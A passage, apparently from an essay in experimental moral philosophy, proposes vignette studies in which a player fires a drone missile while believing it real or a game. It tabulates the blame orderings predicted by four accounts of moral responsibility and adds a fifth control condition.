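To find out, an experimenter could write four versions of the story about the drone and the man on the park bench. The console either controls a real drone or runs a simulation, and the company gives the player convincing evidence either that it is real or that it is a game. The letters introduced earlier stand for the blame that people assign in each version, with K for the ordinary killer, D for the deceived player, P for the ordinary player and E for the player in Ender's position. Four accounts then predict four different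 results:

| Account | Predicted order of blame |
|---|---|
| Belief-relative view | K = D > P = E |
| Strict fact-relative view | K = E > D = P |
| Outcomes matter only when the agent is at fault | K > D > P = E |
| Belief and outcome each add to blame, as in Cushman's results | K > D > E > P |

Every version should include an expert who confirms that nobody in the player's position could have discovered the truth. Otherwise, participants might blame the player in Ender's position for failing to check. Some participants should read one version and others all four, to test whether comparing versions changes their judgments. Besides wrongness, blame and punishment, the questions should cover how bad the result is and what the player ought to feel when he learns the truth. People might think him blameless and still expect him to feel terrible, as they would Williams's lorry driver.

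A fifth version would test whether fiction matters in itself. The drone is real, but its pictures are a minute old, so the missile destroys an empty bench. This player has the same intention as the deceived player and also hurts nobody, but his target exists. If people blamed both equally, any leniency toward the deceived player would be due to the lack of a victim, not the fact that he was playing a game.
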